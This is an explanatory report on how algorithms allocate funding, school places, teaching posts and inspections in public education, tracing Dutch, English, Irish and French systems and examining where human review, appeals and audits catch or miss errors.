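# Human review and accountability when algorithms allocate resources in public education

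## How algorithms divide money, places and staff in public education

Public education systems have to divide scarce resources, including extra money for disadvantaged pupils, places at particular schools, teaching posts, student grants, and support such as tutoring. Many now use allocation systems, which are software that decides or recommends who receives these resources. The software may be a machine-learning model, which derives its rule from past data, or a few lines of arithmetic that an official could do by hand. A mistake in either kind can deprive a pupil of a school place or a school of part of its budget. Human review means that a person re-examines such a decision and can change it, and accountability determines who has to answer for it.

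Schools are already normally funded by rule. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared 31 school systems in *Indicator D6. How are public funds allocated to schools?* (2021). In 2019, 25 of them used funding formulas for at least some of their spending, and 17 used them for every category of spending. The OECD defines a formula as a rule that uses objective criteria and applies to all recipients. Under the alternative, administrative discretion, officials assess what each school needs. More than half of the systems still combined the two.

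### Four types of allocation system

A weighted funding formula counts the pupils in each category, multiplies each count by a set amount and adds up the results. In England, every primary pupil attracts £4,064, according to the Department for Education's *The national funding formula for schools and high needs 2026 to 2027* (2025). Qualifying for free school meals adds £505, qualifying now or at any time in the past six years adds £1,210, and living in the most deprived 2.5% of small areas adds £700. A pupil who meets all three criteria attracts £6,479, before an adjustment for local wages. The school need not spend the extra money on that pupil. The department uses meal eligibility and postcode as proxies for how much extra the whole school is likely to need.

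A risk score estimates how likely a pupil is to have a bad outcome, such as leaving school early, and a threshold turns the estimate into a yes or no. Nevada has used such a score to decide which pupils attract extra funding. More often the score feeds an early warning system, which alerts staff to pupils who may need help. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that these systems do not always need machine learning, since an alert can go out when a student's grade average falls below a set level. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), a comparison of dropout models for online courses, recommends scoring every student after four weeks and having tutors contact those with a predicted probability above 0.30. The 0.30 threshold is meaningful only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 30 of every 100 students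 with a score of 0.30 drop out.

Ranking systems put applicants in order and allocate resources from the top of the list until none are left. The Dutch government gazette, Staatscourant (2023), sets out the rules for a subsidy of €120,000 per primary school site. If applications exceed the budget, primary schools with higher disadvantage scores, adjusted by a divisor, get the money first. Nobody has to choose a cut-off in advance, because the budget and the applications determine it.

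Matching systems are ranking systems with preferences on both sides. Ecuador's education ministry uses one, called deferred acceptance, to place teachers. In its standard form, each teacher applies to a first-choice school. Each school provisionally holds its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of posts, and rejects the rest. Rejected teachers apply to their next choice, which may drop a teacher it already holds in favour of a higher-ranked one. Placements become final when no rejected teacher has a school left to try. EdTech Hub, a research body with UK government support, describes the Ecuadorian system in *How might we enhance education by using AI to make school management* (2025). It also describes its own project in Sierra Leone, where the algorithm weighs teachers' preferences against the number of pupils per qualified teacher. It reports fairer placements and less political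 interference there, though it is assessing work in which it takes part. Italy's education ministry has also used software to post teachers.

Optimisers search for the arrangement with the lowest total of something, usually distance or cost. Gothenburg used a program of this type to assign school places. The results can surprise families. In an invented example, Anna lives 1 km from North School and 2 km from South School, while Ben lives 1.2 km from North and 5 km from South. North has one place left. A ranking by distance gives it to Anna and sends Ben to South, for a total of 6 km. An optimiser sends Anna to South and Ben to North, because the total is then only 3.2 km. Both programs work correctly, but they are designed for different goals, and somebody has to choose which goal to use.

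Real systems often mix these types. The Dutch scheme for disadvantaged pupils began as a weighted formula and now uses a prediction. According to *Herijking risico-indicator onderwijsachterstanden basisonderwijs* (2026), by the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands (CBS), until 2018 a school received funding for an extra 1.2 pupils for each child whose parents both lacked a secondary school diploma, and for an extra 0.3 of a pupil in milder cases. Schools had to spend time asking parents about their education, and the ministry had to pay for checks. The ministry asked CBS for a better predictor based on existing government registers.

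### One decision from goal to appeal

The Dutch scheme is unusually well documented, so one of its decisions can be traced from start to finish. The middle column of the table shows the usual pattern elsewhere.

| Stage | Who usually controls it | Dutch disadvantage funding |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Legislature or education ministry | The ministry wants to reduce disadvantage that stems from a child's circumstances |
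| Data | Schools, registries, statistics office | CBS combines population, education and other registers |
| Rule or model | Ministry analysts, statisticians or a vendor | CBS predicts a score for each pupil |
| Threshold | Ministry or budget holder | The ministry counts the lowest-scoring 15% |
| Recommendation | Whoever runs the software | CBS calculates a score for each school |
| Formal decision | Ministry, municipality or school board | The ministry divides the budget by those scores |
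| Notice | The body that decided | The school receives its pupil counts and a funding decision |
| Appeal | The same body first, then a court | The school objects to DUO, the ministry's executive agency |

The pupil's score starts from a fixed value and moves up or down with each family characteristic. In a guide for schools, CBS puts the starting value at 531.69. Turkish origin subtracts 2.27 points, and a father who finished only primary school subtracts another 1.88. The mother's education, her years in the Netherlands, any formal debt restructuring and the average education of mothers at the school also count. A low total means a high risk that the child will do worse at school than they could in better circumstances.

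Some of the inputs are estimates. CBS had to estimate the education of one or both parents for 22% of children in 2025, according to its *Monitor Risico-indicator onderwijsachterstanden basisonderwijs 2025* (2026). For another 7%, it could not calculate a score and had to impute one, often by using the score of a similar child. Children with asylum status all get the same value, the average for the lowest-scoring 15%, so they always count towards their school's funding. That is a policy choice, although it appears among the technical rules for missing data.

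CBS's *Risico-indicator onderwijsachterstanden basisonderwijs met achterstandsscores per basisschoolvestiging* (2026) sets out in full the threshold and the calculation for each school. Let N be the national average score, L the average among the lowest-scoring 15% of pupils nationally, and P the number of pupils at the school. For each of the school's pupils in that lowest 15%, CBS takes N minus the pupil's score. It adds up these differences, deducts 0.12 × P × (N − L) from the total, and sets any negative result to zero.

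Suppose N is 535 and L is 527, and take two schools with 200 pupils each. One has 40 pupils in the lowest group, with an average score of 527. Its total is 40 × 8 = 320 and the deduction is 0.12 × 200 × 8 = 192, which leaves 128. The other has 20 such pupils, and its total of 160 is less than the deduction, so it gets nothing. A school whose low scorers are typical of the national group gets money only if they make up more than 12% of its pupils. CBS says the deduction is meant to keep the budget from being split into small amounts. Pupils with the same predicted risk can therefore bring in money at one school but not at another.

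The 15% figure is also a choice. In the design study, CBS (2017) and the committee advising it favoured counting the lowest 20%. The ministry later settled on 15%, and CBS attributes both that figure and the formula for adding up the scores to the ministry.

After that, little remains for anyone to decide, because a regulation fixes how the Dutch scores turn into money. The scores are therefore not strictly recommendations, which a person or body would be free to reject. Schools can still object to their pupil counts or to the funding decision. DUO passes the objections it accepts to CBS at two set times a year, and CBS then recalculates and publishes new figures for all schools, using the national averages from the first calculation. An objection can correct the facts about a school, but the recalculation still applies the same 15% and the same deduction.

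In England, a national formula determines how much each local authority receives, and the authority's own formula determines how much each school receives. But authorities must bring their rates closer to the national ones every year. Academies, which are state schools independent of local authorities, receive a statement showing how the government calculated their budget, according to the Department for Education's *Academy general annual grant allocation guide*.

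A private vendor often controls the model stage. Wang (2024), in *Algorithmic decisions in education governance*, argues that the vendor's technical choices are then effectively policy decisions, made with little public oversight. Wang's main cases concern exam grades and teacher evaluation, and the example about dividing school resources is hypothetical. Still, the Dutch threshold, which involves no company, supports the underlying point that a percentage in a formula can matter as much to a school as a vote on the budget.

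### What moving the threshold does

A smaller invented example isolates the effect. A school has ten pupils with the following predicted risks of dropping out:

| Pupil | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The school can pay for two tutoring places. It ranks the pupils and helps A and B, which amounts to a threshold of about 0.70. C gets no tutoring, even though C's predicted chance of dropping out is above 50%. If the budget doubles, the threshold can fall to 0.56 and C and D get tutors too, although neither the pupils nor the predictions have changed.

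Better predictions would not remove the problem. If the scores are well calibrated, their sum is the number of dropouts to expect without extra help, which here is about 4.6. A and B account for 1.55 of those, and the other three or so will come from the eight pupils without a tutor. A fixed threshold of 0.30 would select seven pupils for two places, so the school would need a second rule to choose among them. The scores also do not show who would gain most from a tutor, who may not be the pupil at greatest risk.

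### Automation, review and accountability

Under full automation, the software's output takes effect without anyone examining the individual case. Under decision support, the software supplies information or a recommendation and a person decides. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch student grants moved towards full automation over several decades. Officials once judged each student personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print decisions. Each step that the department automated had to follow a standard form, which left no room for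 the prejudice about sewing or for the phone calls officials used to make to find out how a student was getting on. Eventually the software made nearly all the decisions. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system analysts and software designers are now the key people in such an agency.

Human review can happen under either arrangement. It requires a person or body that examines an allocation and has the power to change it, so an employee who only forwards the computer's list is not reviewing it. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output. An appeal is a review of one decision, started by the affected person or school. A system audit examines the rules, data, code and overall results.

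Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between people or institutions in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences range from a fine to a minister's resignation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still prompt parliament to act.

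This definition excludes some things that are often treated as accountability. England's published rates let anyone check the arithmetic, but publication alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Consultation doesn't count either, because it comes before the decision. When an English local authority consults its schools forum, a body that represents local schools, about next year's rates, the forum is helping to write the formula. Review and accountability can also happen without each other. An appeal may win a pupil a place without anyone having to explain the original refusal, and an auditor's damning report may arrive after the pupil has left school.

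### Individual and systematic error

An individual error is a wrong result for one person or school under a rule that otherwise works as intended. CBS's estimates of parents' education produce some of these errors. The office says its predictions are reliable for groups but not always right for a particular parent. Suppose that pupil C in the example above has a score of 0.62 only because a clerk failed to record some absences, and that the correct score is 0.78. Fixing the record moves C ahead of B. There is only enough money for two pupils, so even this simple correction takes the tutor away from B, who did nothing wrong.

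A systematic error affects everyone to whom a faulty rule, data source or piece of code applies. The Dutch model may contain one, because CBS built it with test results from no later than the 2013/14 school year. If the link between family background and school results has changed since then, the scores will be wrong for whole groups of pupils. CBS updated the model's numbers in 2022 and, at the ministry's request, began a larger revision in 2023. Machine learning can also cause systematic errors. EdTech Hub warns that early warning systems can pick up old inequalities from historical data and flag marginalised pupils too often.

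The two kinds of error require different checks. Suppose the software in the example scores every pupil who has changed schools 0.20 too low. When one of them appeals, the reviewer checks her file against the school's records, finds no mistakes, reruns the calculation and gets the same score. To find the fault, someone has to compare the scores of all the pupils who changed schools with their later outcomes, which a reviewer who has only one pupil's file cannot do.

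## Where people review allocation decisions

People can intervene in an allocation at five points. They can approve the rules before the software runs, check each recommendation, check a selection of them, hear appeals, and audit the whole system. Reviewers see different evidence at each point, so each kind of review misses faults that another could find.

### Approving the rules

Whoever approves the rules can change any part of them, including the criteria, weights, data and threshold. The approver may be a parliament, a ministry or the staff of a single university course. They work from a description of the rules and perhaps a trial run on last year's data. They can't find errors in records that schools have yet to submit, and they have to guess how people will behave once the rules apply.

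Ireland's education ministry approves its own rules for allocating special education teaching hours. It uses a formula to set each mainstream school's hours from a profile of the school. The Department of Education's *The Special Education Teacher (SET) allocation model* (2024), a circular issued after the ministry reviewed the model, dates the model to 2017. In the circular, the ministry told schools to expect their hours by email within days, so principals read the new rules when the result was almost settled. The ministry now updates the profiles every year. The Department of Education and Youth's *The Special Education Teacher (SET) allocation for 2026/27 school year (Primary)* (2026) sets out the current calculation for primary schools.

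France leaves much of this work to individual courses. More than a million people applied for first-year places in higher education in 2025 through Parcoursup, a national platform. Each course has a commission that decides how to judge applicants and publishes its criteria on the platform. In its 2026 instructions to courses, the Académie de Lille, a regional education authority, tells the commissions to follow their published criteria.

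Many of the important choices concern how much weight to give each criterion. Suppose a commission scores applicants on mathematics and French, each marked out of 20. Léa has 16 in mathematics and 10 in French, and Hugo has 12 and 15. If mathematics counts for 70% of the score, Léa gets 14.2 and Hugo 12.9. If it counts for 40%, Hugo gets 13.8 and Léa 12.4. A commission that publishes only the words "results in mathematics and French" hasn't told applicants which weighting it will use.

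### Checking every recommendation

Parcoursup (2026) tells applicants that the commission for each course, not the platform's algorithm, examines their files and ranks them. The national software then sends offers in that order, adjusted for quotas such as those for scholarship holders, and makes new offers as applicants decline places.

A commission can start from a provisional ranking produced by the ministry's decision-aid tool, which applies the commission's criteria. French critics called such tools "local algorithms", and the tools were at the centre of press coverage of the platform's first year, according to AEF info's *Le Comité éthique et scientifique invite à réfléchir au redressement des notes* (2019). Members see an applicant's marks and school reports next to the provisional rank and can move anyone up or down, so in this case the reviewers have full control of the output.

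The commissions have much less chance of noticing that one school marks more strictly than another, because a 13 from a strict school looks the same in the file as a 13 from a generous one, and each commission sees only the applicants who chose its course. Parcoursup's ethics committee, an independent body that French law set up in 2018, raised the idea of adjusting marks for the applicant's school in January 2019. It was still asking for comparable marks seven years later, in the Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master's *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026). Commissions also struggle with applicants who are not coming straight from school. These applicants numbered 381,000 in 2025, including students changing course and adults returning to study, and the committee asks what criteria commissions could use to compare them with school-leavers.

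England's schools inspectorate, Ofsted, allocated inspectors' time using a machine-learning model followed by a human check. Schools graded "good" could receive either a graded inspection or a lighter, ungraded one, and Ofsted wanted to use graded inspections for schools that were likely to have declined. Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools*, last updated in July 2023 and since withdrawn, describes the two stages.

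In the first stage, a model made of decision trees learned from the previous year's inspection results. It used data on each school's circumstances, exam performance and workforce, along with complaints and parents' questionnaire answers. Ofsted tested the model on results from a different period, then used it to give each school a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of falling below "good". Special schools, nurseries and schools with fewer than 11 pupils in the relevant age group got no score.

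In the second stage, senior inspectors in each region reviewed the results before settling the selection. They also considered any inspections since the last routine one, official warning notices, further concerns, and signs of gaming, such as unusually high pupil turnover. Some of this information was new, which gave the inspectors a basis for disagreeing with the score. But parents' complaints appeared in both stages. An inspector who saw a high score and then many complaints might have taken the complaints as confirmation of the score, even though the model had already counted them.

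Ofsted also withheld the scores from the inspectors who visited the schools, according to FE News' *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools* (2019), a repost of Ofsted's own page. Inspectors could therefore judge a school without knowing the model's prediction.

Ofsted no longer makes the decision that this score informed. In April 2024, Ofsted (2024) still described the risk assessment as its most notable use of AI. The following year it consulted on ending ungraded inspections of state schools, as part of a wider reform that it says drew more than 6,500 responses. Under Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2025), in use since 10 November 2025, schools get a full inspection about every four years, though inspectors can come sooner if they have concerns. With a fixed cycle, there are fewer predictions to make and for people to check.

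Ofsted still uses a risk assessment for teacher-training courses but has removed the desk-based review at stage two. The update note of 5 November 2025 to its *Risk assessment methodology* (2020) says that this change "streamlined" the process. If only an agency's own methodology requires a human check, the agency can remove the check by updating that document.

### Ten minutes a file

Suppose a ministry receives 60,000 files and wants someone to spend ten minutes on each. The review would take 10,000 hours, which is a year's work for about six full-time people at 1,600 hours each. But allocations have deadlines, and if the results are due in four weeks, the ministry needs 63 people working 40 hours a week. If it has only ten, they can spend an average of 96 seconds on each file.

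Parcoursup is much larger. Applicants confirmed 14 million wishes and sub-wishes in 2026 for courses outside apprenticeships. Spending ten minutes on each would take 2.3 million hours, although one reading may serve several sub-wishes when courses examine applications jointly. France can attempt this because it divides the work among the courses. About 14,200 such courses were on offer in 2025, and with that number each would average just under 1,000 wishes and 164 hours of reading. Five teachers working full-time could do that in a week. A course with 6,000 applications would need 1,000 hours, so its staff have good reason to rely on the provisional ranking for most of them.

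Reviewers usually save time by reading only the files near the cut-off, where a small correction can change the result. They see the same files as before and have the same power over them, but they have to know where the cut-off is. The ethics committee gives the example of a course with 100 places and 900 applicants, where reading every file would take 150 hours. The cut-off is usually far past rank 100, because at 98% of courses fewer than half the applicants would accept an offer. If 40% accept, the last offer goes to about rank 250, and a commission that reads ranks 200 to 300 needs only 17 hours. If 10% accept, all 900 applicants get an offer, 90 come and ten places stay empty, so there is no cut-off and the hours spent on ranking make no difference to who gets in.

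Reviewing only borderline cases misses the worst individual errors. If a clerk types 6 instead of 16 for Léa's mathematics mark, Léa drops so far down the list that nobody opens her file.

A random sample is drawn from the whole list. Checking 600 of the 60,000 files takes 100 hours. If 1% of all files contain a mistake, the sample will include about six of them, with roughly a 1 in 400 chance of including none. This gives reviewers a fair idea of how common mistakes are, but leaves about 594 uncorrected in the unread files. A sample is also likely to miss rare faults. If a bug affects only six of the 60,000 files, perhaps those of pupils with two home addresses, a sample of 600 has a 94% chance of missing all of them.

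Public bodies that run large systems therefore tend to review rules, or exceptions that someone reports to them. Checking a rule takes about the same work however many people it covers, and one change can reach all of them. According to the ethics committee, 17,000 scholarship holders straight from school entered a course in 2025 that would probably not have made them an offer without the quotas, and no commission had to pick them out one at a time. Exceptions take more work per case, but the public body can wait for the people affected to find them.

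### Appeals after the decision

An appeal panel hears the family's or school's case, which was not available to the software or the people who wrote the rules. The panel can change the result in that case, but it learns nothing about those who did not appeal, and families or schools that received too much have no reason to appeal.

In England, parents can appeal when a school refuses their child a place. A panel of at least three people independent of the school hears the case, and the school must follow its decision. The School Admission Appeals Code, the statutory rules for these hearings, sets a two-stage test. The panel first asks whether the admission rules were lawful and whether the school or council applied them correctly. If unlawful or misapplied rules kept the child from getting a place, the appeal succeeds. The panel also asks whether one more pupil would harm the education of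 the others or strain the school's resources. If so, it moves to the second stage and weighs that harm against the family's reasons for wanting the school.

The test is narrower for the youngest children, because the law limits infant classes to 30 pupils, with some exceptions. If another child would break the limit, the panel cannot weigh the child's case against the school's. It can admit the child only if they lost the place because of an unlawful rule or a mistake, or if no reasonable authority would have refused it. Parents seem to know this, since appeals for infant classes amounted to 1.3% of admissions in the Department for Education's 2025 figures, compared with 4.6% for older primary classes.

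Most admission appeals fail. Panels heard 7,600 primary appeals in the latest reporting year and upheld 15.0%, down from 17.7% a year earlier and the lowest rate since 2016, according to the Department for Education's *Admission appeals in England*. They also heard 27,100 secondary appeals. The secondary success rate was 19.9% the year before, according to Forbes Solicitors' *Latest data shows drop in admission appeals* (2025). Panels heard appeals for only 1.0% of primary admissions, so they changed the outcome for about 15 in every 10,000 children.

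The Department for Education calculates the 15% by dividing successful appeals by appeals heard, whatever the reason for success, so it is not an error rate. A child who wins at the second stage may have been correctly ranked below the cut-off, with the panel deciding that the school can cope with one more. The 85% who lost may include children refused a place under a bad rule that was correctly applied. Over-subscribed schools often rank applicants by distance. If a council's software measured every distance from the wrong gate, a panel could catch the fault in the one case where a parent had measured the route, but it would have no reason to check the other 200 families on the list.

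The government also checks how appeal panels work. The Department for Education's *Academies admission appeals complaints review* (2026) covers complaints from April to November 2025 about appeals at academies, and suggests how the clerks who run the hearings can follow the Code. This review concerns procedure, so it is less directly about an individual child's place than the appeal itself.

Irish schools can ask for a review of the special education hours that a formula allocates to them. For 2026/27, the formula raised the allocation for 32% of schools, lowered it for 21% and left it unchanged for 47%, according to IPPN's *Staffing and SET Allocation Circulars March 2026* (2026), a briefing from the primary principals' network. Principals could apply for a review from 13 April to 1 May. The reviewers work for the National Council for Special Education, a state body, and NCSE (2026) explains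 what they will accept.

A school has to show that something unusual has happened that no one could have anticipated from its profile, and that it can't meet its pupils' needs even when it uses all its existing hours well. New housing nearby, a local trauma or a sharp rise in first-year pupils with the greatest needs may qualify. A panel first reads the application and stops there if it finds no significant evidence. Otherwise, reviewers examine timetables and pupils' support plans, with the names replaced by codes. They work from uploaded documents for schools with fewer than 200 pupils and visit larger ones. A senior panel can then keep the hours unchanged, with or without calling for advice or training, or recommend an increase. The ministry decides the size of any increase, and there is no further appeal.

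These reviewers see far more information about a school than the formula uses, but they have to reject evidence that would expose a fault in the formula. A school cannot get a review based only on a comparison with other local schools. A pupil's newly identified need does not count as grounds either, because the council assumes that arrivals and leavers will roughly balance. If the formula gave every school in one county 10% too few hours, each principal could see that similar schools across the county line had more, but none could use that as the basis for a review. To apply, a principal also has to open the school's timetables to inspection, which protects the hours from misuse but may deter a school that has a good case but untidy records.

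The rule against comparisons can be defended on practical grounds. The council has about two months to finish, and if one school could win extra hours by comparing itself with a neighbour, other schools could do the same. The timetable also helps schools, since they should get an answer before the new school year begins.

Too many exceptions can overload human review, as admission to French master's degrees shows. Recent bachelor's graduates who find no suitable place can ask the rector, the head of the regional education authority, to find them one. The ethics committee describes this procedure as on the verge of implosion and says its backlog and poor results make it of little use. It wants joint commissions of universities and regional authorities to meet between about 20 August and 5 September, which would leave successful students very little time to find somewhere to live. More reviewers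 would not create more places, and the committee would prefer to reduce the causes of these requests, for example by spreading popular courses more evenly across the country.

### Auditing the whole system

A system audit starts with the results for everyone. A standing committee, members of parliament or an audit office may carry it out. With the right data, they can compare groups, follow changes over several years and question the system's purpose. They usually can't tell whether one applicant's mark is wrong, and often they can only recommend changes.

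Parcoursup's ethics committee reports to the minister and parliament every year, and its latest report describes a fault that nobody could have found by reading applicants' files. The committee had long wanted applicants to rank the wishes they were still waiting on, so that an offer from their second choice would end their wait for the third and everything below it. The ministry tried this in July 2023 and July 2024, too late to have much effect, and moved it to early June in 2025. Waiting lists got shorter, but offers came no faster. One main reason involved the extra offers that courses make beyond their number of places, because many applicants refuse. The ministry had set these to zero for every course on 6 June as a precaution, and many courses never restored them.

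The committee has had less success with transparency. When it presented its sixth report in March 2024, its president said that it had already asked several times for clearer ranking criteria and that many possible improvements had not happened, according to News Tank's *Parcoursup : « Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement »* (2024). A parliamentary question on the Assemblée nationale's website lists the national ombudsman, the court of auditors and the Constitutional Council among those who have criticised the lack of transparency. The committee doesn't side with every critic, and in the first chapter of its *7e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2025) it complains that debates about algorithms and selection often produce simplistic and mistaken readings.

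Since a Constitutional Council decision of April 2020, each course has had to publish a report after admissions on how it examined applications. According to the Académie de Lille, the report must describe the criteria precisely and completely, state how important each was, and match what the course displayed beforehand. An auditor can therefore compare the report with what applicants were told. The ethics committee now wants penalties for courses that don't provide the report. It also wants the ministry to publish the code that orders the platform's search results, because the order may influence where people apply. An audit that covered only a course's rankings of applicants would miss people who didn't apply because they never saw the course.

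Members of parliament can ask broader questions. Courbon and Gumbs (2026), in *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, argue that the government presents Parcoursup as a guidance tool although it also limits demand, because there are too few places. Their review found that the platform had not rebalanced the social make-up of higher education at all, according to AFP's *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026). This is compatible with the ethics committee's finding about scholarship quotas. The 17,000 students who benefited were fewer than 3% of the school-leavers who applied, so the quotas can work as designed and still barely change the overall social make-up.

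### What a reviewer needs

To do more than approve the software's recommendations, a reviewer needs enough time to read the case and the reasons for the recommendation, since nobody can find a mistake from a number alone. Reviewers also need the authority to change the result, and information that the software did not use, or they will mostly repeat its calculation. Somebody has to record overrides and the reasons for them so that others can tell whether reviewers improve the decisions. Some laws require some of these conditions, and experiments have tested whether reviewers who have them catch the software's mistakes.

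| Procedure | Time | Reasons | Independent information | Authority | Record of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcoursup commissions | Varies with the number of files | Yes, they set the criteria | Some, from school reports | Full control of the ranking | Public report on criteria and their importance |
| English appeal panels | A hearing for each case | Yes, the school must defend its refusal | Yes, from the family | Binding | National count of successful appeals |
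| Ofsted's senior inspectors, before the 2025 reform | Not stated | A score, with no explanation described | Yes, apart from complaints | Full control of the selection | None described |
| Irish reviews of teaching hours | About two months for all cases | Yes, a published calculation | Yes, timetables and support plans | Can recommend; the ministry decides | Reply to the school only |

English panels come closest to having all five, but they cost the most per case and handle a tiny share of admissions. Parcoursup's commissions have more power over more people, but commissions for popular courses may have very little time to exercise that power.

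The record of overrides is the weakest part of the evidence. Without it, a low override rate is hard to interpret, because the model may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading the cases. To tell which, somebody has to compare outcomes in cases where the reviewer overruled the software with outcomes in cases where the reviewer followed it. This is difficult for school places, since nobody sees how a rejected child would have done at the school. Ofsted could have made the comparison more easily, because its inspectors went on to visit the schools and could have shown whether the score or the senior inspector had been right. Its methodology describes tests of the model against later inspection results, but no equivalent test of the people who checked the model.

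## Why the OECD and teachers' unions ask for human review

The OECD's *Opportunities, guidelines and guardrails for effective and equitable use of AI* (2023) sets out the organisation's joint case with teachers' unions for keeping people involved. The OECD's Secretariat wrote it with Education International, a federation of unions. The federation represents over 33 million education workers in 180 countries, according to Doucet's *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education* (2026). Education ministers and union leaders received a first version at a summit in 2023, and the two organisations revised it after consulting countries and experts. It is a discussion paper, so no government has to follow it.

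Most of its nine guidelines concern classrooms, with advice on internet access, teacher training and screen time. Guidelines 7, 8 and 9 are the most relevant to allocation systems.

### Guidelines 7, 8 and 9

Under guideline 7, education authorities should make sure someone tests digital tools for bias. The OECD and Education International want authorities to consider rules on safety, effectiveness and bias before a tool reaches schools. They also want "institutional mechanisms" to monitor the effects on equity and quality. This amounts to a system audit. The two organisations prefer that algorithms not use demographic characteristics as key inputs. But they recognise that an auditor can't check whether a tool works worse for migrant pupils without knowing which pupils are migrants. A ministry may therefore have to collect sensitive data that the tool never uses.

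Guideline 8 applies to tools that are high stakes for students, teachers or "educational establishments". The authority should explain what such a tool is for and how it reaches its recommendations, and must discuss and negotiate its use with everyone with a stake in it. If a full explanation is impossible, the authority should at least explain the criteria or factors the tool takes into account. A course could meet that minimum by naming mathematics and French as factors without disclosing their weights, as in the earlier example of Léa and Hugo.

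Under Guideline 9, authorities should offer timely human support to people who have a problem and, "when appropriate", a human alternative to the tool. Someone might need support because they believe an automated admission process has made a mistake, or because they want to know how a school application system will use their answers. As an example of a human alternative, the OECD and Education International say that a student who takes an exam at home with a poor connection or no quiet room should be able to have a human invigilator instead of supervision software. They consider a human alternative necessary for any high-stakes evaluation of learners or teachers.

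This support is less than human review, because guideline 9 does not require the helper to have any power over the result. A helpline worker who can explain a refusal but do nothing about it would arguably satisfy the guideline, although its reference to mistakes suggests that the OECD and Education International expect somebody to correct them.

A human alternative is also harder to provide for school places than for exams, where a student who chooses a human invigilator takes nothing from the other candidates. If 100 families compete for 60 places and ten of them ask for an official instead of the software to assess them, the official still has to rank those ten against the other 90. Either the official applies the software's criteria, or the ten families compete under different rules from everyone else.

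The OECD and Education International also say that letting people opt out is not always possible or desirable, because efforts to help disadvantaged groups depend on complete data. In the earlier example of the Dutch disadvantage score, the school with 40 pupils in the lowest-scoring group was left with 128 after the deduction. If ten of those 40 families withheld their data and CBS stopped counting their children in the lowest group, the total would fall by 80 and the deduction would stay the same. The school would be left with 48, a loss of more than 60%. CBS fills such gaps with estimates, which limits the loss but makes the scores less accurate.

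Borgonovi, Bastagli and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to opting out in *AI adoption in the education system*, a paper for the OECD and the Italian foundation Fondazione Agnelli. They want families to have a right to opt out that they can use in practice, without academic penalties. However, they are discussing AI tutors that record pupils' engagement and emotions, and a pupil can do without one without disadvantaging anyone else.

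### The reasons for involving people

The OECD and Education International accept that people make biased decisions too, but they worry that software can amplify a bias and make it systematic. Borgonovi and colleagues add that software changes both the scale of errors and people's confidence in the results. They cite Herrmann and Weigert (2024), who found that predictions of university dropout in Germany were less accurate for students who had attended vocational schools. The algorithms were trained mainly on data from students with a traditional academic background, and they overestimated the risk that other students would drop out.

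Suppose the teachers in a district choose pupils for tutoring and wrongly pass over 60, for all sorts of reasons. Software then takes over and wrongly passes over only 40, but all 40 arrived from abroad in the past year. The software makes fewer mistakes but shuts one group out of tutoring. Its mistakes are also easier to fix, since one change to the model might bring in all 40. The risk of systematic error is therefore a strong reason to check results for whole groups, as guideline 7 proposes, and a weaker reason to review single cases. It does not show that the district should go back to relying on teachers alone.

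Borgonovi and colleagues suggest using predictions as a check on teachers. Italian pupils often keep the same teachers for years, so a teacher's prejudice can hold a child back for a long time. A prediction that conflicts with the teacher's opinion might reveal the prejudice.

The OECD and Education International also worry that people who receive the software's suggestions may increasingly rely on them "as the default position". The tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong is known as automation bias. In *Towards a digital transformation of education*, a chapter in the same OECD volume as the guidelines, Vincent-Lancrin (2023) explains that after an early warning system flags a pupil, people have to step in or ignore the recommendation. Staff formally make the decision, but if they follow nearly every flag, the software is in effect deciding, although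 nobody may have approved it for that purpose.

This worry also applies to some kinds of human review. An official who signs off hundreds of recommendations a week can start accepting them by default as easily as the teacher who first received them. A reviewer can judge better when a parent has complained and brought new evidence, because the reviewer then has a specific reason to doubt the output. The OECD and Education International present their concern as a possibility and cite no experiments on how often people defer to software.

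They also fear that automation could make it harder for people to ask questions and understand the reasons for a decision. Families can't dispute reasons they can't see, so an authority should have to provide them, but the reasons need not come from a person. A head teacher in England can work out much of a school's allocation from the published rates without speaking to anyone. Human decisions can also be unclear, as complaints about the criteria of Parcoursup's commissions show. An explanation may also convince a family that the rule is wrong but leave them with nobody to complain to.

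A risk label can harm pupils even when it is accurate. The OECD and Education International warn that a school might expel pupils who are likely to drop out, or stigmatise those with special needs, instead of supporting them. EdTech Hub adds that labels can lead teachers to lower their expectations unconsciously, and that constant monitoring can make pupils anxious or disengaged.

In these cases people cause the harm by responding badly to a correct prediction, and extra reviewers would only let more people see the label. Limiting who sees it would help more, as Ofsted did when it withheld risk scores from the inspectors who visited schools. A ministry can often do the same with funding, because it can pay a school for its high-risk pupils without telling teachers who they are. A school that offers tutoring can't withhold the label this way, because someone has to tell the pupils to attend.

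The OECD and Education International say that constant dialogue between authorities, unions and others fits democratic values and makes it easier to use tools in a trustworthy way. South Korea's experience with AI textbooks gives some support to the second claim. Education International's *Trust cannot be automated* (2025) summarises a talk on the project by the education researcher Kyungmee Lee at a union conference in Brussels. Teachers, parents and civil society groups strongly resisted the textbooks, partly because of a lack of meaningful consultation, but also because of the cost and the handling of data. Borgonovi and colleagues report that Korea later dropped the national plan and reclassified the textbooks as optional.

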